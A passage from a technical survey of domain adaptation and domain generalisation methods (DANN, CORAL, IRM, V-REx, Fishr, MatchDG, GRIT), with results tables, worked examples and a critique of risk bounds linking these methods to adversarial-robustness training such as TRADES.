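This works only if the classifier has the same error rates for each class in both hospitals. If it detects only 80% of positives in the target, it will label 74% of the scans positive, and the same equation will give 0.77 for p. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) weakens this assumption to **generalised label shift**, which requires only that there is a representation in which each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, even if the raw inputs differ. Training has to find that representation, and again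 only target labels could confirm that it has. Every class in the target must also appear in the source, since no weight can make up for absent examples.

### How the methods rank in recent studies

Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, compared all four measures on the same task. They trained networks on simulated gamma-ray spectra to identify radioactive isotopes. The target domains were measurements from two handheld detectors, one with a lanthanum bromide crystal and one with a sodium iodide crystal, and spectra from a different simulator. The table gives averages over five types of network, with ten training runs for each. The detector columns show accuracy, and the last column shows a score for how well the network reconstructed a mixture of isotopes, where 100 is perfect.

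| Method | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7% | 76.4% | 64.2 |
| DANN | 91.4% | 89.7% | 67.1 |
| MMD | 88.4% | 88.7% | 64.3 |
| Deep CORAL | 86.3% | 86.4% | 63.6 |
| DeepJDOT | 80.9% | 84.2% | 57.4 |
| Mean teacher | 78.5% | 79.3% | 57.8 |

DANN has the best average in every column, though its lead over MMD for sodium iodide is within the usual spread between runs. The ranking also depends on the network type. With a convolutional network, the usual type for images, Deep CORAL did best on both detectors. DeepJDOT's low score in the last column is largely due to one network type, with which it nearly failed. The mean teacher, which applies a consistency loss to noisy copies of each target spectrum, did worse than all four alignment penalties on the real detectors.

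Lalor and colleagues also plotted the features of one network in two dimensions. For the second simulator, DANN brought the domains visibly closer in the plots, but the score rose only from 65.3 to 69.1. For the lanthanum bromide detector, the plots hardly changed, yet accuracy rose from 75.4% to 89.8%. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but this contrast is a reason not to judge a method by how well the domains seem to overlap.

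The study has a weakness common in this field. The researchers hid the target labels during training but kept them for the validation set, and they ran 100 trials to tune each method. If they used those labels to choose the settings, the results are better than developers without target labels could expect. Ganin and colleagues proposed reverse validation, which tunes a method without target labels. Developers train a first model on the source data and use it to label the target data. They then train a second model on those labels, with the source as its unlabelled target, and keep the settings for which the second model best predicts held-out source labels.

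CORAL did much worse in *Biologically Informed Representation Learning for Robust Cross-Center Generalization of MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry* (García-Navarro, Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues, 2026), which identified bacterial species from mass spectra recorded at different institutions. The test sites contributed no data to training, so this was domain generalisation. DANN beat a version of CORAL in all 12 comparisons, in one case by 94.9% to 24.0%. However, this version was part of a model that also reconstructs its input, and that model did badly in several of these tests even without CORAL, so the penalty only partly explains the poor results. A plain network trained directly on the spectra beat DANN in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

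Alignment helped less when the domains differed in many ways at once. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted people's moods and stress from smartphone and wristband data collected in three yearly waves. They gave every method the same number of tuning trials and never used target labels for tuning across waves. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random high case above a random low one, so guessing would score 0.5. For new people within a wave, the best adaptation methods averaged 0.571, and the best models without adaptation averaged 0.557. Across waves, the best adaptation methods averaged 0.529, and the best models without adaptation averaged 0.538. The waves differed in participants, devices and questionnaires as well as in class proportions, so the results don't show which difference caused the drop.

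In *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, Zhang and Liang (2025) reviewed 68 studies that use vibration data to monitor structures such as bridges and buildings. They found that statistical measures such as MMD and CORAL were consistently more common than domain classifiers, and they attribute this to statistical measures being easier to interpret.

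## Penalties across several training domains

In domain generalisation, developers can apply CORAL or DANN only between the training domains. But these domains are all labelled, so developers can also compare the network's responses to the same object in different domains, its average loss in each domain, or the gradients that each domain's data produce.

### Several images of one object

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) divides the features of an image into core features, whose distribution within a class stays much the same across domains, and style features, such as brightness or posture, whose distribution may change. Developers only need to know, for some of the images, which ones show the same object. They don't need to know what the style features are or which domain an image comes from. Two photographs of the same turtle,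 one in the sea and one on a beach, differ only in style, so a network that responds to them differently must be using style features.

The **conditional variance penalty** is the variance of the network's outputs within each group of images that share an object and a label:

task loss + λ · (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²

The inner sum runs over the images in group Sⱼ, μⱼ is their average output, and m is the number of groups. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen apply the penalty to the logits. An image with no partner forms its own group and adds nothing to the penalty. For a pair with outputs a and b, the variance is (a − b)²/4, so the penalty is again the squared-distance consistency loss, with a second photograph in place of an altered copy.

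On 20,000 artificial data points, 500 of them extra views of objects already in the data, the penalty cut the error under a style shift from about 51% to almost 0%. A few hundred pairs were enough because the style feature was a single direction in a plane. For logistic regression with style features that act linearly on the image, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that the loss from ordinary training grows without limit as the style shift grows, while the penalised model's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data and λ increase. The proof requires at least as many grouped examples as style features.

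The penalty weight λ can also be related to the size of the expected shift. If the penalty is the standard deviation of the loss within groups, setting λ = √ξ approximately minimises the worst loss over all style shifts of size up to ξ. This holds only for small shifts and for style features that vary little in the training data.

### Why matching classes is not enough

Developers could also align each class separately, using true labels here instead of predicted ones. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows that this can fail even when the alignment is perfect. Its example can be read as an instrument that adds an offset α to a true value and reports both the sum and the offset. The label is positive when the true value is at least zero.

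| Domain | Offset | True value, negatives | True value, positives | Sum, negatives | Sum, positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

Within each class, the sum has the same distribution in both training domains, so a representation that keeps only the sum has zero penalty. A cut-off at 1.5 classifies every training example correctly, but in the test domain it misses three quarters of the positives, and accuracy drops to 62.5%. Subtracting the offset from the sum would give 100% accuracy in every domain, but that solution has a nonzero penalty because the true values of the positives run from 1 to 3 in one training domain and from 0 to 2 in the other.

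The example depends on this difference within the class. Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional alignment is a sound objective if the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in all domains. But in an experiment where that was roughly true, class-conditional versions of DANN, MMD and CORAL reached only 56% to 65% accuracy on the test domain, compared with 58% for ordinary training. They conjecture that the network learns an easy spurious feature early and keeps it because that feature can also satisfy the penalty. Matching points with the same stable feature gave 78%, though that method used information the others lacked.

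They therefore penalise the distance between representations of the same object in different domains:

task loss + λ Σ dist(Φ(xⱼ), Φ(xₖ))

where Φ is the representation and the sum runs over matched pairs. A zero penalty means that the representation of an object does not change with the domain. The task loss again has to prevent collapse.

Often nobody knows which inputs show the same object. **MatchDG** tries to learn the matches:

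1. Pair each input with a random input of the same class from another domain.
2. Train a representation that makes matched inputs more similar to each other than to inputs of other classes.
3. Every few passes through the data, pair each input again, this time with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain.
4. When this has settled, train a classifier with the loss above, using the learned matches.

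Step 2 minimises a contrastive loss, −log [e^(s(j,k)/τ) / (e^(s(j,k)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(s(j,i)/τ))], where s is cosine similarity, k is the match of j, i runs over inputs of other classes and τ is a constant. The method assumes that causal features, the ones that determine the label, are more similar between inputs of the same class than between inputs of different classes.

Rotated handwritten digits are a good test because the true matches are known. Each rotation angle is a domain, and the test domains are 0 and 90 degrees.

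| Training angles | Ordinary training | Random matches within a class | MatchDG | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30, 45, 60 | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30, 45 | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

MatchDG helped most when there were few training domains, although only 29% of its matches were correct. The gap between its results and the last column shows how much it would gain from better matches.

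Results on medical images were less consistent. Mahajan and colleagues used chest X-rays from three sources and created a shortcut by shifting all the healthy training images downwards. A version of MatchDG that also matched images with their augmented copies raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one source and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another. On the third, its accuracy was 60.6%, slightly below the 60.9% from ordinary training.

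### How far a few imperfect pairs go

Collecting some true pairs may be easier than learning matches. A hospital could scan a few patients on two machines, or someone could edit the background of a few photographs. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, ask how many pairs are enough and how good they must be. They assume that domains differ only in features that do not cause the label. Their method, **Noisy Counterfactual Matching**, minimises the task loss while constraining the model to make the same prediction for both members of a pair.

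For a linear predictor with weights w, this constraint means w·d = 0, where d is the difference between the two inputs. If a pair differs by (0, 1), the second weight must be zero. Ideally, each pair removes one spurious feature, so removing 20 of them requires 20 clean pairs that vary in different ways.

Real pairs also differ in ways they shouldn't. If two pairs differ by (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), the only weights that satisfy both constraints are (0, 0), which makes the predictor useless. The method therefore finds the directions in which the pairs differ most and constrains only those. Here the direction of greatest difference is (0, 1), so the first weight remains free.

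Bai and colleagues bound the error in a new domain by the error in the training domains plus a term for the diversity and quality of the pairs. In a later version of the paper, where the method is called GRIT, the error due to imperfect pairs is proportional to

δ = √((σ²/g + σ⁴/g²)/k)

Here k is the number of pairs, σ² is the noise variance, and g measures how much the pairs vary in the spurious direction they cover least. The variety of the pairs can matter more than their number. With σ² = 0.01 and 100 pairs, δ is 0.01 when g = 1 but 0.14 when g = 0.01, and bringing it back down to 0.01 would take almost 200 times as many pairs.

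The paper also has a bound for the ordinary squared consistency loss on the same pairs. It includes the terms

λσ²‖w*‖²/2 + ρ²/(8λ(g + σ²))

where w* is the best predictor that uses only stable features and ρ is the size of the shift. A larger λ reduces the second term but increases the first, because the noise makes the penalty act on stable features too. With σ = 0.1 and ‖w*‖, ρ and g all equal to 1, the best λ is about 5 and the terms add up to 0.05, however many pairs there are. An experiment with artificially coloured digits agrees with this. The two methods performed similarly with few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs GRIT reached 80.0% and the consistency loss 71.4%.

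Another experiment shows why the pairs must cover every spurious feature. In pictures of cars, both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on its worst group was 20.4%. GRIT raised this to 56.7% with 256 pairs that differed only in background, and to 43.8% with 256 pairs that differed only in the object. With 128 pairs of each kind, it reached 71.9%.

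### IRM: one classifier for every domain

Pairs are not the only way to tell stable features from spurious ones. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. They start from a regression problem with three variables:

- X₁ is random with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

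The task is to predict Y, and σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs relies mostly on X₂, with a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both. Only X₁ is safe to use in a new domain, where X₂ might be set to a million. But the variance of X₁ differs between the training domains, so a penalty such as CORAL would discourage the network from using X₁.

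**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is optimal in every domain at once:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every domain e

where Rₑ is the average task loss in domain e. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that inputs with the same representation have the same average label in every domain. If turtles make up 80% of the pictures with blue backgrounds in one domain and 90% in another, the background fails the condition.

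Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace them with a penalty. Their practical version, **IRMv1**, multiplies the network's output by a number w fixed at 1 and penalises the slope of each domain's loss with respect to w:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

With the usual convex losses, a zero penalty means that no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in any training domain. Predicting Y = X₁ gives zero penalty, but predicting Y = X₂ does not, because the best scaling factors would be 0.95 and 0.98 rather than 1. A network that always outputs zero also has zero penalty, so the task loss is still needed.

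As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) restates their result, Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that the predictor stays invariant in all domains, including new ones, if the representation and classifier are both linear and the training domains are diverse enough.

### V-REx and Fishr: equal losses and equal gradients

**V-REx**, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises differences in average loss between the m training domains:

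(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ + λ · (1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²

where R̄ is the mean of the domain losses. Suppose one predictor has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 in two domains, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary training has no preference between them, because both average 0.5. The variances are ((−0.3)² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09 and 0, so with λ = 1 the totals are 0.59 and 0.50, and V-REx prefers the second predictor. The idea is that a loss that varies between known domains may rise further in an unknown one.

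A zero penalty guarantees only that the training domains have equal average losses. In the regression problem above, predicting Y = X₁ gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, so the penalty is 25. Predicting Y = X₂ gives an error of 1 in both domains, so the penalty is 0. V-REx favours the spurious feature, X₂, because the stable feature, X₁, predicts less accurately in the noisier domain. V-REx is best suited to domains where the label is about equally hard to predict.

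**Fishr**, by Ramé and colleagues, compares gradients. For each example, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, and for each domain it computes the variance of every entry over the examples. With vₑ as the vector of these variances and v̄ as its mean over the domains, the penalty is

λ · (1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

If the gradients for one weight are −1 and 1 in the first domain and −3 and 3 in the second, both averages are 0, but the variances are 1 and 9, so the penalty is 16 when λ = 1. When the penalty is zero, the gradients have the same variance in all training domains, but their averages may still differ. Using a simplified model, Wang, He and Cui (2026) predict in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that Fishr gradually reduces a network's reliance on a shortcut as λ grows, but does not eliminate it at any finite λ.

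Large networks can often fit every training example, which weakens all three penalties. Mahajan and colleagues found that the IRM penalty fell to zero under ordinary training once the training error did. When every example's loss is close to zero, the losses and gradients also differ little between domains, whatever features the network uses. The distance between matched representations did not fall to zero with the training error.

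### Where IRM fails

The most general objection is that a penalty can fail to exclude unstable features when there are too few training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label while others, the environmental features, vary by domain. Suppose there are two environmental features. In the first domain they average (2, 1) for turtles and (−2, −1) for tortoises, and in the second (1, 2) and (−1, −2), with the same spread. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for turtles and −3 for tortoises in both domains. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition exactly and has a lower training loss than one that ignores it. A third domain with averages of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would reveal the problem, because the sum would average 2 and −2 there.

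Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, the predictor it finds generally relies on some of those features. Datasets usually have only a few domains, and images probably have far more environmental features.

For non-linear networks, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data but uses them elsewhere. The predictor's IRMv1 penalty is tiny, yet in a sufficiently different domain it behaves like a network trained without the penalty. If the spurious correlations are reversed in that domain, it is wrong almost every time. The paper extends these results to V-REx and similar methods. The construction proves that such predictors exist, but not that training would find them.

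Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can fail where exact IRM succeeds. They simplify Coloured MNIST, a problem introduced with IRM, to two clues about a label: the digit's shape and its colour. In the original problem, the shape is wrong 25% of the time, and the colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two training domains but 90% in the test domain. Ordinary training relies on colour, while IRM and IRMv1 both learn to use only shape.

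Kamath and colleagues then lower the shape's error rate to 10% and set the colour's error rates in training to 20% and 25%. The table shows the squared-error losses, halved as in their paper.

| Colour is wrong | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | IRMv1, λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 now does worse on the test domain than training with no penalty. Its condition is that rescaling the output does not reduce the loss. A predictor that uses colour also meets this condition, and it has a lower training loss than the one that uses only shape. Adding more training domains does not fix this as long as the colour's error rate stays below 28% in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training,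 but not worse.

Small samples cause another problem. Kamath and colleagues took a version with three training domains where the method works and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. With λ → ∞, the only remaining solution was always to predict zero. A moderate λ is less fragile, but they know of no principled way to choose it. They also point out that the original Coloured MNIST experiments used test data to choose the settings for IRMv1.

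These objections have partial replies, though the weakness of IRMv1 itself is hardly in dispute. Léon Bottou, who co-authored IRM, contributed part of Kamath and colleagues' analysis of the false solutions. Kamath and colleagues note that Rosenfeld's non-linear example relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the network memorise them. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the domains overlap substantially, and who give sample-size guarantees for a version that requires only approximate invariance.

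Kamath and colleagues also prove that, for exact IRM, two training domains are almost always enough to identify every invariant predictor if the inputs take finitely many values and the domains vary smoothly enough with some underlying quantity, such as the colour's error rate. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result, because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, which makes a coincidence like the sum of 3 unlikely. Continuous features can be combined in infinitely many proportions, so it is possible to find a combination that fits.

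Bai and colleagues tested the three penalties with and without matched pairs, training only a small classifier on features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. They used 256 pairs for Coloured MNIST and 240 for Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird. The figures are test accuracy for Coloured MNIST and accuracy on the lowest-scoring group for Waterbirds.

| Objective | Digits | Digits, with GRIT | Birds | Birds, with GRIT |
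|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 78.8% |
| V-REx | 54.8% | 68.2% | 48.3% | 81.0% |
| Fishr | 65.3% | 68.9% | 47.2% | 80.8% |

All three penalties beat ordinary training on both problems when they used pairs. Without pairs, they helped greatly on the problem designed to demonstrate IRM but did worse than ordinary training on the bird data. Bai and colleagues chose the settings using validation data with group labels or held-out colour domains, so developers who know less about the shift they will face should expect smaller gains.

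## Shared equations and risk bounds

TRADES protects a network against an attacker who alters pixels, and DANN prepares one for a new dataset. Both add a term to the task loss that grows when the network treats two sets of inputs differently. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in research on fairness and on spurious correlations. One explanation is that in each of these problems, developers can measure the network's error on one set of inputs but want a low error on another, so they try to limit the difference between its responses to the two.

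Part of the similarity also comes from fields borrowing each other's methods. Liu and colleagues report that early fairness papers mostly reused DANN with a sensitive attribute in place of the domain, and that domain generalisation largely extended domain adaptation methods. They nevertheless describe the methods as independent solutions that converged. Because of this borrowing, the similarity is weaker evidence of a common principle than it would be if each field had developed its methods independently.

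### Two master equations

Liu and colleagues reduce most of the methods in their survey to two "master equations". The first generalises DANN:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(f(x), y) − λ ℓ(h(f_k(x)), c) ]

Here f is the network with weights θ, and f_k(x) is the representation after its first k layers. A second classifier, h, learns to predict c from that representation, while the network learns to make c hard to predict. The fields differ in what c represents.

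| Problem | What h learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Whether an input comes from the source or the target |
| Domain generalisation | Which training domain an input comes from |
| Fairness | A sensitive attribute, such as gender |
| Spurious correlations | The class label, from a suspect cue such as texture |

The last row fits the equation only loosely. Without domain labels, developers put their knowledge into the design of h. For example, they build h to detect only texture and train the main network to keep texture information out of its representation. If h could use every feature, the penalty would discourage the network from representing anything that predicts the class, including a turtle's feet and shell.

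The second master equation is adversarial training with any kind of alteration:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ ε

The distance d determines which changes count as small. One branch of domain adaptation replaces the search for x′ with a generative network that redraws labelled source photographs in the style of the target domain. Developers can also weight each example in either equation. Fairness researchers use these weights to emphasise minority groups, much as others use them to correct for label shift.

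### From a discriminator to a distance

Developers could apply the first master equation to adversarial training by treating the original images as one domain and their attacked copies as another. A discriminator would then try to tell originals from copies. Liu and colleagues argue that it isn't needed, because every copy comes from a known original. The developers can penalise the distance D between the two outputs directly:

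(1/n) Σ [ max ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ D(f(x′), f(x)) ]

The distance is simpler to train with and is also a stricter penalty. Suppose the network gives a tortoise the feature 0 and a turtle the feature 1, and an alteration swaps these features. The originals have the features 0 and 1 and the copies have 1 and 0, so no discriminator can separate the two sets, although the squared distance within each pair is 1. If every copy has the same features as its original, however, the two sets are identical and any alignment penalty between them is zero.

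Developers who have paired examples can replace the discriminator with a penalty on the distance between each pair's features at the same layer, and keep all the invariance the discriminator would enforce there. Developers with scans from two hospitals can't do this because they don't know which scans to compare.

### How well one equation fits three methods

According to Liu and colleagues, the last formula becomes adversarial training when λ = 0, TRADES when D is the KL divergence, and adversarial logit pairing when D is the squared distance. The first claim is exact, and the third is close, although Kannan and colleagues also included the task loss on the original image.

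TRADES fits the formula loosely. It computes the task loss on the original image and searches for the copy with the largest KL divergence, rather than the highest task loss as in the formula. When the penalty weight is zero, the formula gives adversarial training, but TRADES gives ordinary training, which provides almost no robustness to attack.

The two searches can pick opposite copies. Suppose the network misclassifies a turtle, giving "turtle" a probability of 0.3 and "tortoise" 0.7. One allowed copy gets the probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and another gets (0.7, 0.3). The formula selects the first copy, because its task loss is 2.30 and the other's is 0.36. TRADES selects the second, because its divergence from the original prediction is 0.34 and the other's is 0.15. TRADES then penalises the difference between the correct prediction on the copy and the wrong prediction on the original, although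 the task loss on the original still pushes the network towards the right answer.

An equation that covered all three methods exactly would have to leave open which input the task loss uses and what the search maximises, as well as the choice of D.

### A domain discriminator in adversarial training

Some researchers have deliberately combined the two approaches. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, added DANN's domain classifier to adversarial training. One version of their method, DIAL, has the loss

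CE(p(x), y) + λ KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) − r · (domain loss on x and x′)

where r sets the strength of the gradient reversal. Without the last term, the loss is TRADES with the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the original derivation. A second version replaces the KL term with the task loss on the attacked copy.

One argument is that pairs make a discriminator unnecessary because the KL term already compares each pair. DIAL can be used to test this argument. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. ATDA is an earlier method that adds CORAL and MMD penalties to adversarial training.

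| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL, KL version | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| DIAL, task-loss version | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| ATDA | 76.91% | 43.27% | 40.08% |

Compared with TRADES, the KL version gains 1.8 points under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real but small. The discriminator acts on a hidden layer while the KL term acts on the output, so testing whether the discriminator itself helps would have required another run with a paired distance on the same hidden layer.

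The task-loss version mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy. On SVHN, the KL version reached 51.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.25% for plain adversarial training, which lacks the KL term, so some of the gain may come from that term. Liu and colleagues say that earlier attempts to use DANN's structure against attacks had shown little benefit.

### Worst-case alterations in domain adaptation

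*Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) brings the worst-case search into domain adaptation. The method alters each source and target image in two ways. First, it applies a random pair of operations from a list of 17, such as rotation or a change of contrast. Second, a small network computes from the image how to shift, rotate, scale or shear it. A gradient reversal layer trains this small network to increase the KL divergence between the main network's predictions for the original and the altered copy, while the main network is trained to reduce it.

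The total loss is

task loss on source + λ_c · KL(random copy) + λ_t · KL(worst-case copy) + λ_e · entropy on target

The entropy term favours confident predictions on target images. A stop-gradient holds the prediction for the original fixed in both KL terms. No term compares source features with target features, even though the gradient reversal layer comes from DANN.

On PACS, with three styles as sources and the fourth as the unlabelled target, the method averaged 92.3% accuracy. Training on the sources alone gave 78.6%, or 79.4% with the same random alterations. DANN reached 87.0% with those alterations, and the best competing method, an adversarial one called MDD, reached 90.9% without them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the consistency loss, because the method also includes the entropy term and the researchers used PACS to choose the strength of the alterations.

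Xiao and colleagues point to a cleaner comparison between two earlier methods that train a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. The method that adds a consistency loss had higher average accuracy, by 0.7 points on PACS, 1.4 on Office-Home and 3.5 on a third dataset.

In domain generalisation, replacing the consistency loss with the ordinary task loss on the altered images gave similar accuracy. All the training images have labels in that setting, so training on the altered copies may already provide most of the penalty's benefit. In adaptation, the task loss cannot use the target images because they have no labels.

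### One optimal-transport problem for four settings

In *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Le and colleagues (2022) tried to derive such methods from a single problem. They start from **distributionally robust optimisation**, which minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. The loss in the usual form of this problem depends only on the altered example, so it cannot compare that example with the original, as the KL term in TRADES does.

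Their method, GLOT-DR, gets around this by grouping each original with several copies. It sets an infinite transport cost for moving the original or changing a label, so only the copies can move, and each stays within ε of its original. The quantity to maximise is

α · local term + β · global term + task loss

The local term adds up the differences s between originals and their copies, which makes it a consistency loss. The global term compares the original examples as groups, as an alignment penalty does. Phan and colleagues also add a term that favours spreading the copies out. They prove that the worst distribution then draws a copy x′ of a labelled image x with a probability proportional to

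exp{ κ [ α s(x, x′) + ℓ(f(x′), y) ] }

For an unlabelled image, the task loss ℓ drops out, which leaves a search much like that of virtual adversarial training.

The constant κ controls how much more often the method draws damaging copies. Suppose only two copies are possible, and the expression in square brackets equals 1 for the first and 3 for the second. As κ approaches 0, the two copies become equally likely, which amounts to random augmentation. With κ = 1, the method draws the second, more damaging copy 88% of the time, and with κ = 3, 99.8% of the time. As κ increases further, the method approaches worst-case search.

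Phan and colleagues apply GLOT-DR to domain adaptation, domain generalisation, semi-supervised learning and adversarial training. They report that both the local and the global term improved on existing methods in all four settings.

The theory explains the local term better than the global one. The maximisation involves the copies, so the theorem determines how to choose them. The global term depends only on the originals, which are fixed, so the maximisation does not change it. Replacing the global term with CORAL or MMD, or removing it, would not affect the theorem, so the framework allows an alignment penalty but gives no reason to use one.

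### Three bounds side by side

The risk bounds are also similar. In each, a known risk plus a discrepancy gives an upper limit on an error that developers want to reduce. The table compares Ben-David and colleagues' bound for domain adaptation, the bound behind TRADES, and a theorem from Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper.

| Bound | Error it limits | Known risk | Discrepancy | Unmeasured remainder |
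|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Target error | Source error | Largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers disagree | J, the lowest combined error of a single classifier on both domains |
| TRADES | Robust error | Task loss on original images | Average of the largest surrogate loss between an image's score and a copy's score | Lowest achievable natural error and task loss |
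| Wang and colleagues | Robust error | Training error | Sum of the distances between the outputs for each image and its worst copy | None in the formula, but it relies on strong assumptions |

The bounds differ in the last column. Training cannot raise the lowest achievable error in the TRADES bound, because that error does not depend on the network, but an alignment penalty can raise J.

Adversarial training assumes only that small changes to an image preserve its label. An attacked image of a turtle, for example, still shows a turtle. Domain adaptation needs a much riskier assumption about how classes correspond across domains, because the labels of the target images are unknown.

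Levi and colleagues adapted a domain-adaptation bound to attacked images, which gives a case in between. For a classifier h,

error on attacked images ≤ E(h*_adv) + L(h, h*) + L(h*, h*_adv) + discrepancy

where h* and h*_adv are the best possible classifiers for original and attacked images, E is the error on attacked images, and L is the rate of disagreement on originals. The first and third terms play the part of J. Because the attacked images have labels, developers could at least estimate these terms by training classifiers on each kind of image. The domain penalty in DIAL addresses only the discrepancy.

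### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues intended their theorem to support penalties on the distance between paired outputs. Let f(x) be the vector of softmax probabilities, and let x′ᵢ be the allowed copy of training image xᵢ to which the network gives the lowest probability of the correct class. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error ≤ training error + Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖₁ + φ(|Θ|, n, δ)

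The last term, φ, accounts for the difference between the n training images and new ones. If the set Θ of possible models is finite, φ = √((log|Θ| + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

The theorem uses five assumptions. The paper's A3 is absent because only a later result needs it.

- **A1:** Alterations preserve the correct label, and altered versions of independent images remain independent.
- **A2:** The output for an altered image is at least as close to the output for its own original as to that for any other image.
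- **A4:** The usual conditions for generalisation bounds hold, such as independent samples.
- **A5:** The altered distribution with the highest expected error is also the one with the highest error on the training sample.
- **A6:** When the worst alteration changes the prediction, the probability of the correct class falls by a factor of at least e, about 2.72. In addition, that probability is at least 1 for every allowed copy.

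The proof begins with the images that the network classifies correctly in their original form but misclassifies once altered. By the first part of A6, the task loss rises by at least 1 for each, so the total rise is at least the number of such images. Replacing the rise in loss with a distance between outputs requires the second part of A6, because the logarithm has a slope of at most 1 only for values of 1 or more. A2 then lets Wang and colleagues write the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs as a sum over pairs.

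The first problem is that the paper does not divide this sum by n, although error rates and the Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size are both averages. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the typical distance were 0.4, as in the earlier example with three kinds of animal, the sum would be 20,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would not restrict it at all. The average distance would have to be below 0.00002 for the sum to be below 1.

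The second part of A6 is a more serious problem. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, and with finite logits they never reach it, so no ordinary network satisfies the assumption. If one did, it would give the correct class a probability of exactly 1 for every training image and every allowed copy. The training error and all the distances would then be zero, and the theorem would reduce to an ordinary generalisation bound for a network that makes no robust errors in training.

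Dividing by n and dropping A6 does not give a valid bound either. Suppose a network assigns every turtle image the probabilities (0.51, 0.49) and its worst copy (0.49, 0.51), and does the same for tortoise images with the classes swapped. The training error is 0 and the average distance is 0.04, yet an attacker can make the network misclassify every image.

A weaker result holds without A2, A5 or A6. Call the lead of the correct class over the next most probable one the margin. To change a correct prediction, an alteration has to move the output by at least the margin, measured in ℓ1 distance. For any positive number m, it follows that

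robust training error ≤ training error + share of images classified correctly with margin below m + (1/m) · average of max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁

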